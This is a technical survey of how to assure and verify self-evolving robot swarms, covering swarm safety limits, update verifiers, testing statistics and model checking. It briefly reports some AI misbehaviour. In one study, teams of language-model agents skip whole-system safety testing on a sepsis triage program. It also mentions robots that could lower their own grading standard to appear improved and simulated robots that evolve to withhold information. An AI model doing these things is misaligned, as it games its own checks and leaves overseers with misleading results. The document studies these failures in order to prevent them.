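| How the risk arises | At least one unsafe update in a day | Ten or more in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each robot | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
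| Half shared, half independent | 40% | 1 in 200 |
| Entirely shared | 1% | 1 in 100 |

All three cases average about one unsafe update per day, so a supervisor who tracked only the average could not tell them apart. But ten or more unsafe updates at once would happen about once in 36,000 years in the first case and almost twice a year in the second.

The probabilities are invented, and how strongly failures are correlated would depend on how the robots share what they learn. The theory of Jung and colleagues gives reason to expect substantial correlation, because in it a policy with an above-average reward spreads by copying, whether or not it is safe. Safety requirements therefore have to limit both each robot's failure rate and the number of robots that can fail from the same cause.

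### Measurable limits for a robot cloakroom

AERoS is a process for assuring the emergent behaviour of swarms. Assurance is planned work that gives justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted AERoS from AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine-learning components. They illustrate it with a swarm that runs a public cloakroom at events of 50 to 10,000 people. The robots take visitors' jackets, store them in small boxes and bring them back.

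In the first stage, the engineers describe the robots and their surroundings and list the hazards, such as robots blocking a critical path. They trace how a failure in one robot could spread through its neighbours until it endangers people. The resulting safety requirements do not depend on any particular algorithm.

The second stage turns these into measurable limits. Abeywickrama and colleagues set limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case. The table gives their main examples.

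| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| High-impact collisions (above 0.5 metres per second) | Fewer than 1 per day without faults; fewer than 2 with faults |
| Robots standing still for more than 10 seconds outside the delivery site | Fewer than 10% of the swarm at any time |
| Speed near people | Below 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of trained staff; below 0.25 within 3 metres of a visitor |
| Approaches to within 2 metres of a person | Fewer than 10 per 1,000 seconds for the whole swarm; fewer than 20 with faults |
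| Supervision | 5 to 20 robots per trained person; fewer than 5 robots asking staff for help at once |
| Total communication failure in 10% of the swarm | High-impact collisions rise by less than 0.1%; stationary robots and encounters with people by less than 10% |
| Failure of half the wheel motors in 50% of the swarm | The same limits as for communication failure |

Under the supervision rule, the 200-robot warehouse would need between 10 and 40 people to supervise it. The limit on approaches to people is fully a swarm requirement because it caps the total number of approaches by all the robots. A robot can check its own speed, but it can't tell from its own behaviour how many times the others have come close to someone.

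In the third stage, the engineers decide what evidence they need. They must repeat the simulations for each kind of fault and with floors that slope by up to 20 degrees. A box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. This stage also limits each robot to storing up to 2 gigabytes and exchanging data only with robots within 5 metres.

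The designers then write the algorithm for the individual robots, by hand or with the help of artificial evolution, and test whether the swarm does its job. The fifth stage is to check this algorithm against the safety limits. Simulations or physical trials suit the motor faults, because the physics of a broken wheel is hard to model formally. A probabilistic model can show how long robots are likely to stand still. In the last stage, the engineers install the algorithm on the real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and run trials in realistic conditions with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

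Every stage contributes to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported directly by evidence. For example, the claim that the robots do not endanger visitors could rest partly on the claim that they stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor, which could be supported by speed records from simulations and trials. If a robot passes a visitor at 0.4 metres per second, it is clear which claim has failed. If the requirement were only that "robots shall move carefully near people", people could disagree about whether the robot had met it.

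Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the requirements, and they checked all but one in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square. The exception was a rule that the swarm may operate only where people carry devices that send their location to the robots. The simulated laboratory is much smaller than the site of an event with thousands of visitors, and they list a worked example of the whole process as future work.

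Some of the limits also need more thought. If a swarm has one high-impact collision per day, a 0.1% increase means one extra collision in 1,000 days, and it would take millions of simulated days to distinguish that increase from chance. Although the engineers identified blocked paths as a hazard, none of the published limits requires the robots to keep a particular place, such as an exit, clear. Ten of the 200 warehouse robots could keep moving around in front of the fire door all morning without breaking the limit on standing still, though they would break the earlier rule of at most six robots in that aisle.

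### Who checks the whole

A swarm-wide limit has little effect if every member assumes that someone else is checking that it is followed. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found this problem in teams of software agents built on language models (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). Those agents had no bodies and did not change themselves, so applying the finding to self-evolving robots is an inference.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview,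 the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

A model's gap on one task poorly predicted its gap on the next. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview lost 3 points, the smallest gap of the five models, while the others lost between 12 and 17. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore do not predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

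Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The link was much weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

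Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the complete system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single-agent level. On the recommender task, it did so only partly for one of the five models. The written requirements alone made the agents somewhat more cautious but did not make them test more. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

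Swarm robots could have less access to information than these programmers, who could at least open any file in a shared folder. A robot with short-range radio may be unable to tell that the swarm is blocking an exit on the other side of the building. Putting one robot in charge of safety would help only if it received information from every part of the swarm, and the swarm would then depend on that one robot. An outside monitor that counts robots and collisions but lets the swarm steer itself might be a reasonable compromise.

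### What robots that change themselves would add

Abeywickrama and colleagues designed AERoS for emergent behaviour and left the adaptation of individual robots for future work. They suggest that AMLAS could cover this adaptation. But AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it would not by itself cover a robot that retrains after every shift.

The cloakroom requirements would still apply after an update, because they describe what the swarm may do and not how it does it. But the fifth stage checks one algorithm, and its test results no longer apply to a robot that has replaced that algorithm. With daily updates, the safety case could be out of date by the end of the first day.

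A self-evolving swarm would therefore need further requirements. The table lists requirements inferred from the studies described so far, with figures invented for the warehouse.

| Requirement | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what may change | Robots may revise their routes, but not the standard by which they grade themselves | A robot that lowers its own standard can appear to improve |
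| Tolerance of bad updates | The swarm stays within its other limits when 10% of the robots adopt the same bad update | AERoS has tests like this for communication and motor faults, but not for learning |
| Limits on shared changes | At most 20 robots adopt the same lesson in one day | Shared errors can affect the whole swarm at once |
| Compatibility between versions | The limits hold for every permitted mix of old and new controllers | Robots will not all change at the same moment |
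| Limits on drift | Average speed near people rises by no more than 2% per month, even while it is below the maximum | Small changes can add up before anyone notices |
| Preserved caution | After each update, robots still stop in every test where a person is in the way | Agents became less safe after learning only from harmless tasks |
| Reliable signals | Robots announce at least 95% of free charging points | Simulated robots in competition evolved to withhold information |
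| Responsibility for swarm-wide limits | A named person, with a monitoring system, checks the totals and can halt updates | Software agents in teams neglected the safety of the complete system |

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) offers some indirect support for the limit on drift. It argues that many robot faults develop gradually and that it is better to deal with them before they hinder the swarm. In tests, this approach did as well as or better than waiting for failures in almost all cases. However, the study concerned faults rather than learning. Wear nearly always makes a robot worse, whereas a change in a learning robot's behaviour may be the improvement its owner wanted, so a limit on drift would sometimes block good updates.

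Some of these requirements conflict. If only 20 of the 200 robots may adopt a lesson each day, a useful lesson takes ten days to reach them all, and until then the swarm runs a mixture of old and new controllers. Letting all the robots adopt it overnight would avoid the mixture but expose the whole swarm to any mistake in the lesson. The engineers would have to decide which risk they can test for more thoroughly. The answer may differ between a change in a robot's braking distance, which affects every robot behind it, and a change in how a robot plans its trips to the charger.

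## Checking a change before a robot adopts it

Swarm-wide limits are of little use if each robot can install any change it likes. In the roadmap that Feng and colleagues propose, a verifier checks each update before the robot adopts it, and a formula defines which update to look for. The robot searches for the software change ΔS and the hardware change ΔH that maximise

J(S ⊕ ΔS, H ⊕ ΔH; E) − λₛCₛ(ΔS) − λₕCₕ(ΔH)

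subject to the conditions

R(Zₜ₊₁) ≤ ε

Cₛ(ΔS) + Cₕ(ΔH) ≤ β

H ⊕ ΔH ∈ 𝓗

The robot picks the update with the highest expected performance after subtracting costs, as long as the risk is acceptable, the total change stays within a limit and the hardware stays within a safe set.

| Symbol | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| S, H | The robot's present software and hardware | Its controller and memory; its wheels and lifting fork |
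| ΔS, ΔH | The proposed changes | Shorter waits at crossings; no new parts |
| ⊕ | Applying a change, in whatever way the system allows | Installing new settings |
| E | The environment over the next k time steps | Next week's traffic |
| J | Expected performance | Shelves delivered per hour |
| Cₛ, Cₕ | The costs of the software and hardware changes | Hours of retraining; parts and labour |
| λₛ, λₕ | How heavily each cost counts against performance | Deliveries that an hour of retraining has to earn back |
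| Zₜ₊₁ | Software, hardware and environment together, after the update | The changed robot in next week's traffic |
| R, ε | The risk, and the highest acceptable risk | Collisions per 10,000 meetings at crossings; at most 10 |
| β | The total budget for change | A cap on retraining and refitting |
| 𝓗 | The set of safe hardware configurations | Forks and grippers that the frame can carry |

The check subtracts a change's cost from its benefit and also counts that cost against the budget. It uses risk only as a limit, so no number of extra deliveries can justify a risk above ε.

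The formula takes J and R as given, so engineers would have to work out how to estimate them. Engineers would also have to prevent the robot from changing either one, for the same reason that a robot should not revise the standard it uses to grade itself.

### One update, from proposal to rollback

Suppose two warehouse robots sometimes reach a crossing at the same moment. Both should stop and exchange messages to decide which goes first. Each robot fails to stop in 1% of these meetings, perhaps because it notices the other too late. They collide only if both fail to stop. If their mistakes are independent, they collide once in 10,000 meetings, well below the engineers' limit of 10 in 10,000.

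Robot A's records show that it loses 40 minutes a week to stops that turn out to be unnecessary. This exceeds a threshold the engineers set in advance, so it triggers the part of the software that adjusts the controller. The learning process produces a candidate controller that stops less readily and would make robot A drive on in 8% of meetings.

In simulation, the candidate meets robots with the old controller 100,000 times and collides with them 80 times. The 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 9.6 in 10,000, just inside the limit. Next, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, the candidate runs on the robot's real onboard computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This can expose delays that a pure simulation misses. Finally, robot A drives the new controller in a closed-off aisle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assuring robots that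 learn, recommends increasing realism and the risk of harm gradually, as these steps do. It also recommends correcting the simulation whenever a physical test reveals a failure the simulation missed.

Ten robots then use the new controller for a week. Before they start, the engineers write down which signal they will watch, at what value they will end the trial, how fast the robots must respond and who decides. If the week goes well, the engineers extend the release to 50 robots and then to all 200. Each robot keeps the old controller in storage and returns to it if collisions rise.

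Delivering the software is quick. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that engineers could update the code on 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes, although updating firmware, the low-level software in devices such as motors, remained a nuisance. Varadharajan's *Communication, Coordination and Organization of Practical Robot Swarms* (2022) presents a method for robots to pass updates to each other while they work, tested in simulation and on real robots. MIST Lab's *OTA Updates for Robotic Swarms* shows field trials with three kinds of drone and a ground robot. In all these swarms, people supplied the updates. A bad update could spread just as quickly, reaching every robot long before a week's trial could expose it.

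Rollback is harder in a swarm than on a single machine. Suppose warehouse robot A adopts a new controller and robot B spends a week adapting to it. If A then goes back to its old controller, nobody has tested how the old A works with the adapted B. A may also have passed the change to other robots, and restoring A doesn't remove those copies. A rollback plan would therefore have to cover every robot that received or adapted to the change, including any out of radio range when the order goes out.

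### Two safe updates that are unsafe together

Suppose robot B independently makes the same discovery as robot A. Its candidate also drives on in 8% of meetings and passes every test against robots with the old controller. The table shows collisions per 10,000 meetings between A and B.

| | B has the old controller | B has the new controller |
|---|---|---|
| A has the old controller | 1 | 8 |
| A has the new controller | 8 | 64 |

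The limit is 10 per 10,000. Each update alone stays below it, but the two together give a rate of 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, or 64 per 10,000, which is more than six times the limit. Each robot learned to take a risk that was acceptable only because the other one nearly always stopped.

The formula breaks down when more than one robot is updating itself. For robot A, robot B is part of the environment E, and Feng and colleagues model the next environment as a result of the present one and A's own action. To estimate R correctly, A's verifier would also need information about the updates B is about to adopt, and vice versa. The risk limit has to apply to the combination of updates, which no single robot selects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a similar problem within one robot, where parts that each pass verification can fail together because they rely on incompatible assumptions.

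A trial on a few robots can easily miss this. Suppose the 200 robots have 2,000 meetings a day at crossings, spread evenly over all pairs. If ten robots have the new controller, only one meeting in 442 is between two of them. That is about 32 meetings a week, with 0.2 expected collisions. There would be two or three collisions across the whole warehouse that week, when one or two is normal, and the engineers would probably approve the release. Once all 200 robots had the new controller, there would be about 13 collisions a day.

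Assigning the ten robots to the same few aisles would help, because they would then mostly meet each other. They would do so about 700 times in a week, and the engineers could expect four or five collisions, when the limit allows fewer than one. If an update affects how robots interact, its trial should therefore keep the updated robots together, even though scattering them across the warehouse looks more representative.

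### How many trials are enough

If an update fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

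A test that allows no failures also rejects many updates that meet the limit. Robot A's candidate, with a true rate of 8 in 10,000, has only a 9% chance of completing 3,000 meetings without a collision. Even the old controller, at 1 in 10,000, would fail about a quarter of the time. Under such a test, only an update far safer than the limit requires will pass reliably. To pass other updates that meet the limit, engineers have to run many more trials and allow some failures, as in the simulation of 100,000 meetings.

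Physical testing cannot keep up with a swarm that changes daily. If staging one meeting takes a minute, testing an update in 3,000 meetings takes 50 hours. If each of the 200 robots proposes one update a day, testing them all would take 10,000 hours a day. Even if the entire swarm stopped making deliveries and tested in pairs around the clock, it could supply only 2,400 hours of testing a day.

Simulation is much faster than physical testing, but its results are only as accurate as its model of floors, sensors and delays. Engineers can also easily overestimate how independent their test cases are. Three thousand meetings at one crossing on a dry floor give little information about how robots will behave on a wet floor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated test cases by the mechanism that causes the failure, so that engineers do not mistake many variants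 of one case for broad coverage.

### When an update voids the evidence

The 3/n bound applies to the controller that went through the trials. If the robot then changes how it judges the distance to other robots, the results of the 3,000 meetings no longer apply to it. Most of that evidence probably still holds if the robot changes only the order in which it visits the chargers.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* generalises this point. A claim that a robot is trustworthy applies to one combination of system version, task, body, environment, authority and evidence. The paper's framework grades such claims on six levels.

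| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0, none | No claim, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits, under continuous supervision |
| T2, partial | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to step in |
| T3, conditional | A complete task under specified and tested conditions |
| T4, high | Several tasks in a tested setting, including foreseeable failures that the robot handles without immediate help |
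| T5, sustained | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change under control |

The same robot can be at T3 for moving shelves and at T0 for a task it recently taught itself. Strength in one respect cannot make up for weakness in another, so a very capable robot with poor control over its updates stays at a low level. A level can also lapse, for example when the configuration changes or monitoring stops working.

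A self-evolving swarm would need T5, because at any lower level the claim holds only until the next important update. At T5, a working process determines after each change which of the old evidence still counts and which permissions the robots may keep. T5 does not mean that the robots are safe everywhere. The levels are a proposal, not a certification scheme, and the framework leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field. The framework also concentrates on individual systems, so a rating for a swarm would presumably have to cover the permitted mixes of versions as well.

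### Restricting what robots can propose

If there are too many updates to test, one remedy is to prevent some of them from arising. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish limits on which changes a system can generate from rules on which changes it may keep. They stress that a self-evolving system inherits the updates it accepts, so one bad decision can shape many later versions. Two of the systems in their survey, both for software agents without bodies, restrict which changes can arise.

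*MermaidFlow* (2025) represents an agent's workflow as a diagram of connected steps, each with a declared type of input and output. An evolutionary search may insert, delete, replace or reconnect steps, but only where the types match. If each permitted edit keeps a diagram valid, so does any sequence of them. A language model proposes the edits and sometimes breaks the rules, so a checker rejects invalid diagrams and the model generates replacements. More than 90% of the resulting workflows produced valid program code, compared with about 50% for AFlow, a method that edits the code directly. *MermaidFlow* averaged 80.75% on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, slightly above the 79.35% of the best competing system.

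These rules guarantee that the steps fit together, but not that the resulting workflow is safe. Suppose a warehouse robot's workflow has a step that takes in a route, checks it for people and passes on a corrected route. The step's input and output have the same type, so the rules would allow the search to delete it. To prevent this, the designers would have to mark the step as permanent.

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, go further and admit a new program only if an automatic verifier can prove that it meets a written specification for every valid input. The programs call on language models and other neural networks, whose answers nobody can predict, so each call has a guard around it:

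1. The model proposes an answer, and a checker compares it with a contract, such as "the speed is between 0 and 0.25 metres per second".
2. If the answer breaks the contract, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times in the experiments.
3. If every attempt fails, a simple fallback program supplies an answer that provably meets the contract.

The contract therefore holds whatever the model learns, though later training can change how often the fallback runs. This matters for a robot that keeps learning, because most test results go out of date when the model's parameters change.

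In the experiments, none of the admitted programs broke its specification. The method found a provable program for 33 of 35 formula-finding tasks. In simulated airline customer service, the same search without the specification broke company policy in 25.5% of cases and resolved 44.7% of requests. With the specification, it never broke policy and resolved 52.6% of requests. That test had only 38 conversations, so the improvement amounts to three more resolved requests. Across five benchmarks, the fallback supplied the final answer in 2.1% to 21.6% of cases, usually with poor results.

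The proofs depend on people supplying correct specifications, checkers and basic components. They also don't cover computing time, which would be a serious gap for a robot two metres from a crossing and waiting for a fifth attempt. Proving that a program never requests more than 0.25 metres per second is much easier than proving that the robot never hits anyone, because collisions also depend on brakes, floors and people.

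By inference, a well-chosen contract could solve the problem of robots A and B. Suppose each robot may enter the crossing only after the other has confirmed that it will wait, and a robot that has confirmed must stay put until the other has left. If both robots obey this rule, the worst outcome is that they both wait. They cannot be in the crossing together, whatever else they have learned, because each relies only on the other keeping the contract.

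### Controlling the order and number of updates

Where no such contract exists, engineers can stagger the updates. Robot A adopts its new controller first, and the verifier then tests B's candidate against it. The verifier finds 64 collisions per 10,000 meetings and rejects the candidate. The first robot to update uses up the acceptable risk, so B's update is rejected even if B works at a busier crossing where a new controller would help more. Staggering is also slow, although robots that never meet could update at the same time.

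Capping the number of versions in use keeps the number of combinations to test manageable. With v versions there are v(v + 1)/2 possible pairings, including pairs of robots with the same version. Three versions give six pairings, which need 18,000 trials at 3,000 each. If each of the 200 robots has a different version, there are no same-version pairs, but the remaining 19,900 pairings need about 60 million trials. Even those trials would cover only pairs, and a traffic jam can take dozens of robots to form. But with fewer versions, more robots share any mistake and the swarm has less variety to learn from.

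The amount of testing also depends on what the learning process can change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot's slower planning software should only propose movements, while fast local controllers enforce tested limits on speed and force. If nightly learning can change routes but not the braking loop, earlier braking tests remain valid after each update. Those tests don't cover every effect of an update, though, since the robots that blocked the fire door could have done so with perfect brakes.

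### Whether checks defeat the purpose

A robot that learns to cope with a wet floor needs the change while the floor is wet, so approval that takes a week comes too late. The results of Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checks need not reduce performance, but in their airline test, following company policy was part of doing the job well. In a warehouse, the check may forbid the faster behaviour.

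*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that scrutiny should rise with the importance of the change. A minor change might need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body, its physical authority or its core behaviour might need a new evaluation of the whole system, and perhaps a person's approval. Engineers could also test a range of settings in advance, for instance all braking distances between one and two metres, in every combination with the other settings. A robot could then switch between settings in that range immediately, and only changes outside it would have to wait for new tests. This would probably preserve much of the benefit of adapting quickly to problems that the engineers foresaw, such as wet floors, but much less for unforeseen ones.

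The answer works only if someone can tell a minor change from a major one beforehand, and a major change can look minor. New memory entries alone made the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested much less cautious, and a filter might have passed those entries as minor. It is safer to classify an update by what it could affect than by how small or familiar it looks.

Small changes also accumulate. If a speed increase below 5% counts as minor, ten increases of 4% make a robot 48% faster without a full evaluation. The budget β in the formula does not prevent this, because it limits each update separately. Engineers could instead measure the total change since the last full evaluation and require a new one when the total passes a threshold.

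They would need a similar total across robots, because minor changes can also coincide, as the detours past the fire door did.

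## Proving how a whole swarm can behave

A test covers only the cases someone ran. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot. For swarms, the main alternative is model checking, an automatic, exhaustive search of a mathematical model for states that violate a stated property. It can prove that something never happens, but only in the model. Researchers have applied it almost entirely to swarms that do not evolve, so extending their results to self-evolving robots requires further argument.

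### Checking a foraging swarm

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher checked a fixed swarm that gathers food. Each robot is always in one of five states.

| State | What the robot does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Looks for food | Starts grabbing if it finds food; heads home after 50 seconds without any |
| Grabbing | Tries to pick up food it has found | In each time step, succeeds with probability 0.8 or loses the food to another robot with probability 0.1; gives up after 50 seconds |
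| Depositing | Carries food to the nest | Rests |
| Homing | Returns without food | Rests |
| Resting | Waits in the nest | Searches again after 50 seconds |

Engineers write the property they want to check in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. Suppose they want to know how likely a robot that has found food is to pick it up before losing it. In temporal logic, the question is

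P=? [ grabbing U depositing ]

where U means "until". Call the answer x. In each step the robot picks up the food with probability 0.8, loses it with probability 0.1, and otherwise is back where it started. Leaving out the time limit, which makes almost no difference here,

x = 0.8 + 0.1x

so x = 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. PRISM, the model checker that Konur and colleagues used, does calculations like this for every state in a model. A thousand simulated attempts would give a similar figure, but they could miss a rare sequence of events altogether.

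The same notation works for the whole swarm. Searching uses up energy and food supplies it, and Konur and colleagues asked how likely the swarm is to have at least as much energy as it started with at every moment from 2,000 seconds until the end of the run at 10,000 seconds:

P=? [ (t < 2,000 or energy ≥ starting energy) U t = 10,000 ]

PRISM returned 0.59 for a query that covered swarms of 100 to 500 robots and every probability of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm gained energy when that probability was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below. The 0.59 therefore probably reflects the share of settings with enough food, not the odds for a particular swarm in a particular place.

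PRISM also confirmed that a swarm starting with 2 million units of energy would never fall below 1.9 million. This result is closer to what a supervisor would want, because predictability requires bounds that are stated in advance.

### How the cases multiply

Suppose 20 robots each run one of three controller versions. There are 3^20 ways to assign the versions, or about 3.5 billion. But if robots with the same version are interchangeable, only the number of robots running each version matters. The number of ways to divide 20 robots among three versions is

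C(22, 2) = 231

Konur and colleagues applied the same idea, which they call counting abstraction, to the robots' states. They kept one copy of the five-state diagram and added a counter to each state. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 25% chance of finding food, the model moves five of them to the grabbing state. Without this shortcut, they could not have checked even tens of robots.

The shortcut loses some information because the counters follow averages. In a real swarm, nine or more of those 20 robots would find food at the same moment about one time in 25. If the danger is too many robots converging on one place, a model that always moves five could miss it.

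More detailed models quickly become too large to check. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) report in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* that researchers whose models closely followed each robot's real controller could check only swarms of fewer than four robots. Schupp and colleagues also object that most proofs about swarms leave out the robots' physics, which may affect how the group behaves. They propose models that combine discrete states with continuous motion, but these can also grow exponentially with the number of robots.

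Symmetry reduction saves work in a different way, by treating equivalent situations as one. Three robots driving north in formation across an empty floor are in essentially the same situation as three driving east in the same formation. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) therefore fixes one robot's position and direction and describes the others relative to it. For three robots on a grid of 8 by 8 cells, this cut the number of states from 134.2 million to 1.1 million. On a 6 by 6 grid, one check took seven minutes instead of almost ten hours.

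Their robots were identical, and their grid wrapped around at the edges, so every cell was like every other. A fire door would break much of this symmetry, because the robots' positions relative to it would matter.

Self-change also limits how much a model shrinks when robots are treated as interchangeable. Twenty interchangeable robots can be spread over five states in 10,626 ways. With three controller versions, there are 15 combinations of state and version, and the number of arrangements rises to about 1.4 billion. If every robot has its own version, no two are interchangeable, and there are 5^20 arrangements, or about 95 trillion. Konur and colleagues cite models of about 10 billion states as examples of what PRISM could handle.

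### From a few robots to any number

Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every possible swarm size at once, so that the proof still applies if a warehouse later adds robots. It often relies on a cutoff, a number of robots c such that the property holds either for every swarm of c or more robots or for none of them. Engineers who know the cutoff need to check only the swarms up to that size.

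Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, applied this to the alpha algorithm, a set of rules meant to keep robots within radio range of each other. A robot with enough neighbours drives straight on. If it loses them, it turns back, and when it finds them again, it makes a random 90-degree turn. The designers want every robot to keep regaining contact for as long as the swarm runs.

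The method has three steps:

1. Follow one robot in full and replace all the others with a single abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states the others occupy, but not how many robots are in each. If the property holds in this model, it holds for every swarm size.
2. If the property fails, the failure may be a false alarm, because the abstract robot can behave in ways that no real group could. The program therefore looks for a number of real robots that can reproduce everything the abstract model does. That number is a cutoff.
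3. Check each swarm size up to the cutoff.

For robots on a 5 by 5 grid that wraps around, the cutoff was three robots, and the property failed there. In the failing case, two robots set off east and one sets off west. The lone robot loses contact and turns back east, but all three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. The same failure can happen in any larger swarm, for example when the extra robots travel with the pair. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. A direct check of five robots took 197 seconds, and a direct check of seven did not finish.

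The method assumes that the robots are identical and fairly simple and that their environment has a finite number of states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that this rules out studying collision avoidance. Some swarms also have no cutoff, in which case the search may never end.

A cleverer program could not remove this last problem completely, because the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) proves this for systems that agents can join and leave. A swarm of unlimited size can act as a computer's memory. The number of robots in one state stores one number, the number in another state stores a second, and the environment runs the program. These numbers can change as robots join or leave. A program that could verify every such swarm could also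 predict whether every such computer eventually stops, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

The 2019 paper does give a procedure that always finds an answer for a restricted kind of swarm, in which each robot reacts only to which actions the others take, not to who takes them or how many do. The procedure gives every robot two extra states, "not yet joined" and "gone", so that a swarm whose membership changes can be treated as one with a fixed but unknown number of robots.

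One of its examples shows why departures matter. A controller lets one train at a time into a tunnel and turns the light green again when the train comes out. If a train drops out of the system while in the tunnel, the light stays red forever. A warehouse robot that left for repair while still holding a reservation for a crossing could block the crossing in the same way.

Lomuscio and Pirovano study swarms of robots that act at random in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. They again find that the general problem is undecidable and offer a procedure that solves some cases. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, adds faults to the description of the individual agent and checks whether the group's property still holds. This suggests that engineers could treat a foreseeable kind of bad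 update as one of these faults.

### Comparing a model with real robots

A proof about a model is useful only if the real robots behave like the model. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined this using the cloakroom task from AERoS and five robots running a fixed program. In an arena 3.7 metres square, the robots wandered at random until they found one of three carriers (platforms for transporting coats), then took it to a strip along one wall.

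There was a marked fire exit in a corner on the other side. Robots were supposed to stay out of a red zone in front of it and enter the amber zone around the red one only one at a time. The AERoS limit of fewer than 10% of robots standing still also applied, so in a swarm of five, no robot was allowed to stand still.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one that included friction and collisions. They built formal models from the averaged results and checked about 55 properties with PRISM. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots, tracked by cameras around the arena.

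Robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators, in the formal models and in the tests with real robots. For the simple simulator, PRISM also produced a counterexample, a step-by-step trace that ended with a robot in the red zone about 11 seconds into the run. The violations are not surprising, since the robots had no way of recognising the zone. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it.

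The results differed much more on how serious the violations were. The table gives the average number of seconds out of 200.

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 | 73 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 | 44 |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 | 80 |

The formal model built from the simple simulator was even less accurate, with a robot in the red zone in only 14 of its 200 time steps. An engineer who trusted the detailed simulator would have expected two or more robots near the exit for 11 seconds, but the real figure was four times as high.

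These figures are rough because the robots moved at random, there were few trials, and the cameras sometimes lost a robot under a carrier, once for almost 23 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect that the gap might shrink over many trials, but say physical tests are too expensive to find out. They also noticed that robots in the simple simulator were more often avoiding obstacles than searching for carriers or moving them. In the worst case, such a swarm could keep moving without getting anything done.

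PRISM worked from averaged simulation data, so its search was exhaustive only over behaviour that the simulators had produced. An update that changed how the robots moved would require a new model.

### Proofs about learned controllers

Neural networks are harder to check than hand-written rules because their inputs can vary continuously, so a verifier can't go through the possible states one by one. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended parameterised verification to any number of agents that share one trained network.

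The researchers' example is a game in which agents guard a colony. An agent that guards loses two points of health. An agent that rests gains one point if another is on guard, but loses three if nobody is. The researchers trained the network with four agents, froze it, and then asked whether two agents could be alive after three, four or five rounds. This was impossible for a colony of two and possible for every colony of three or more.

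They also asked whether the agents are certain to survive whichever permitted actions they choose. Survival is not guaranteed for even one round, because all the agents may rest at the same time. For safety, this second question is usually the more important one, because a swarm that can keep a fire door clear may also be able to block it.

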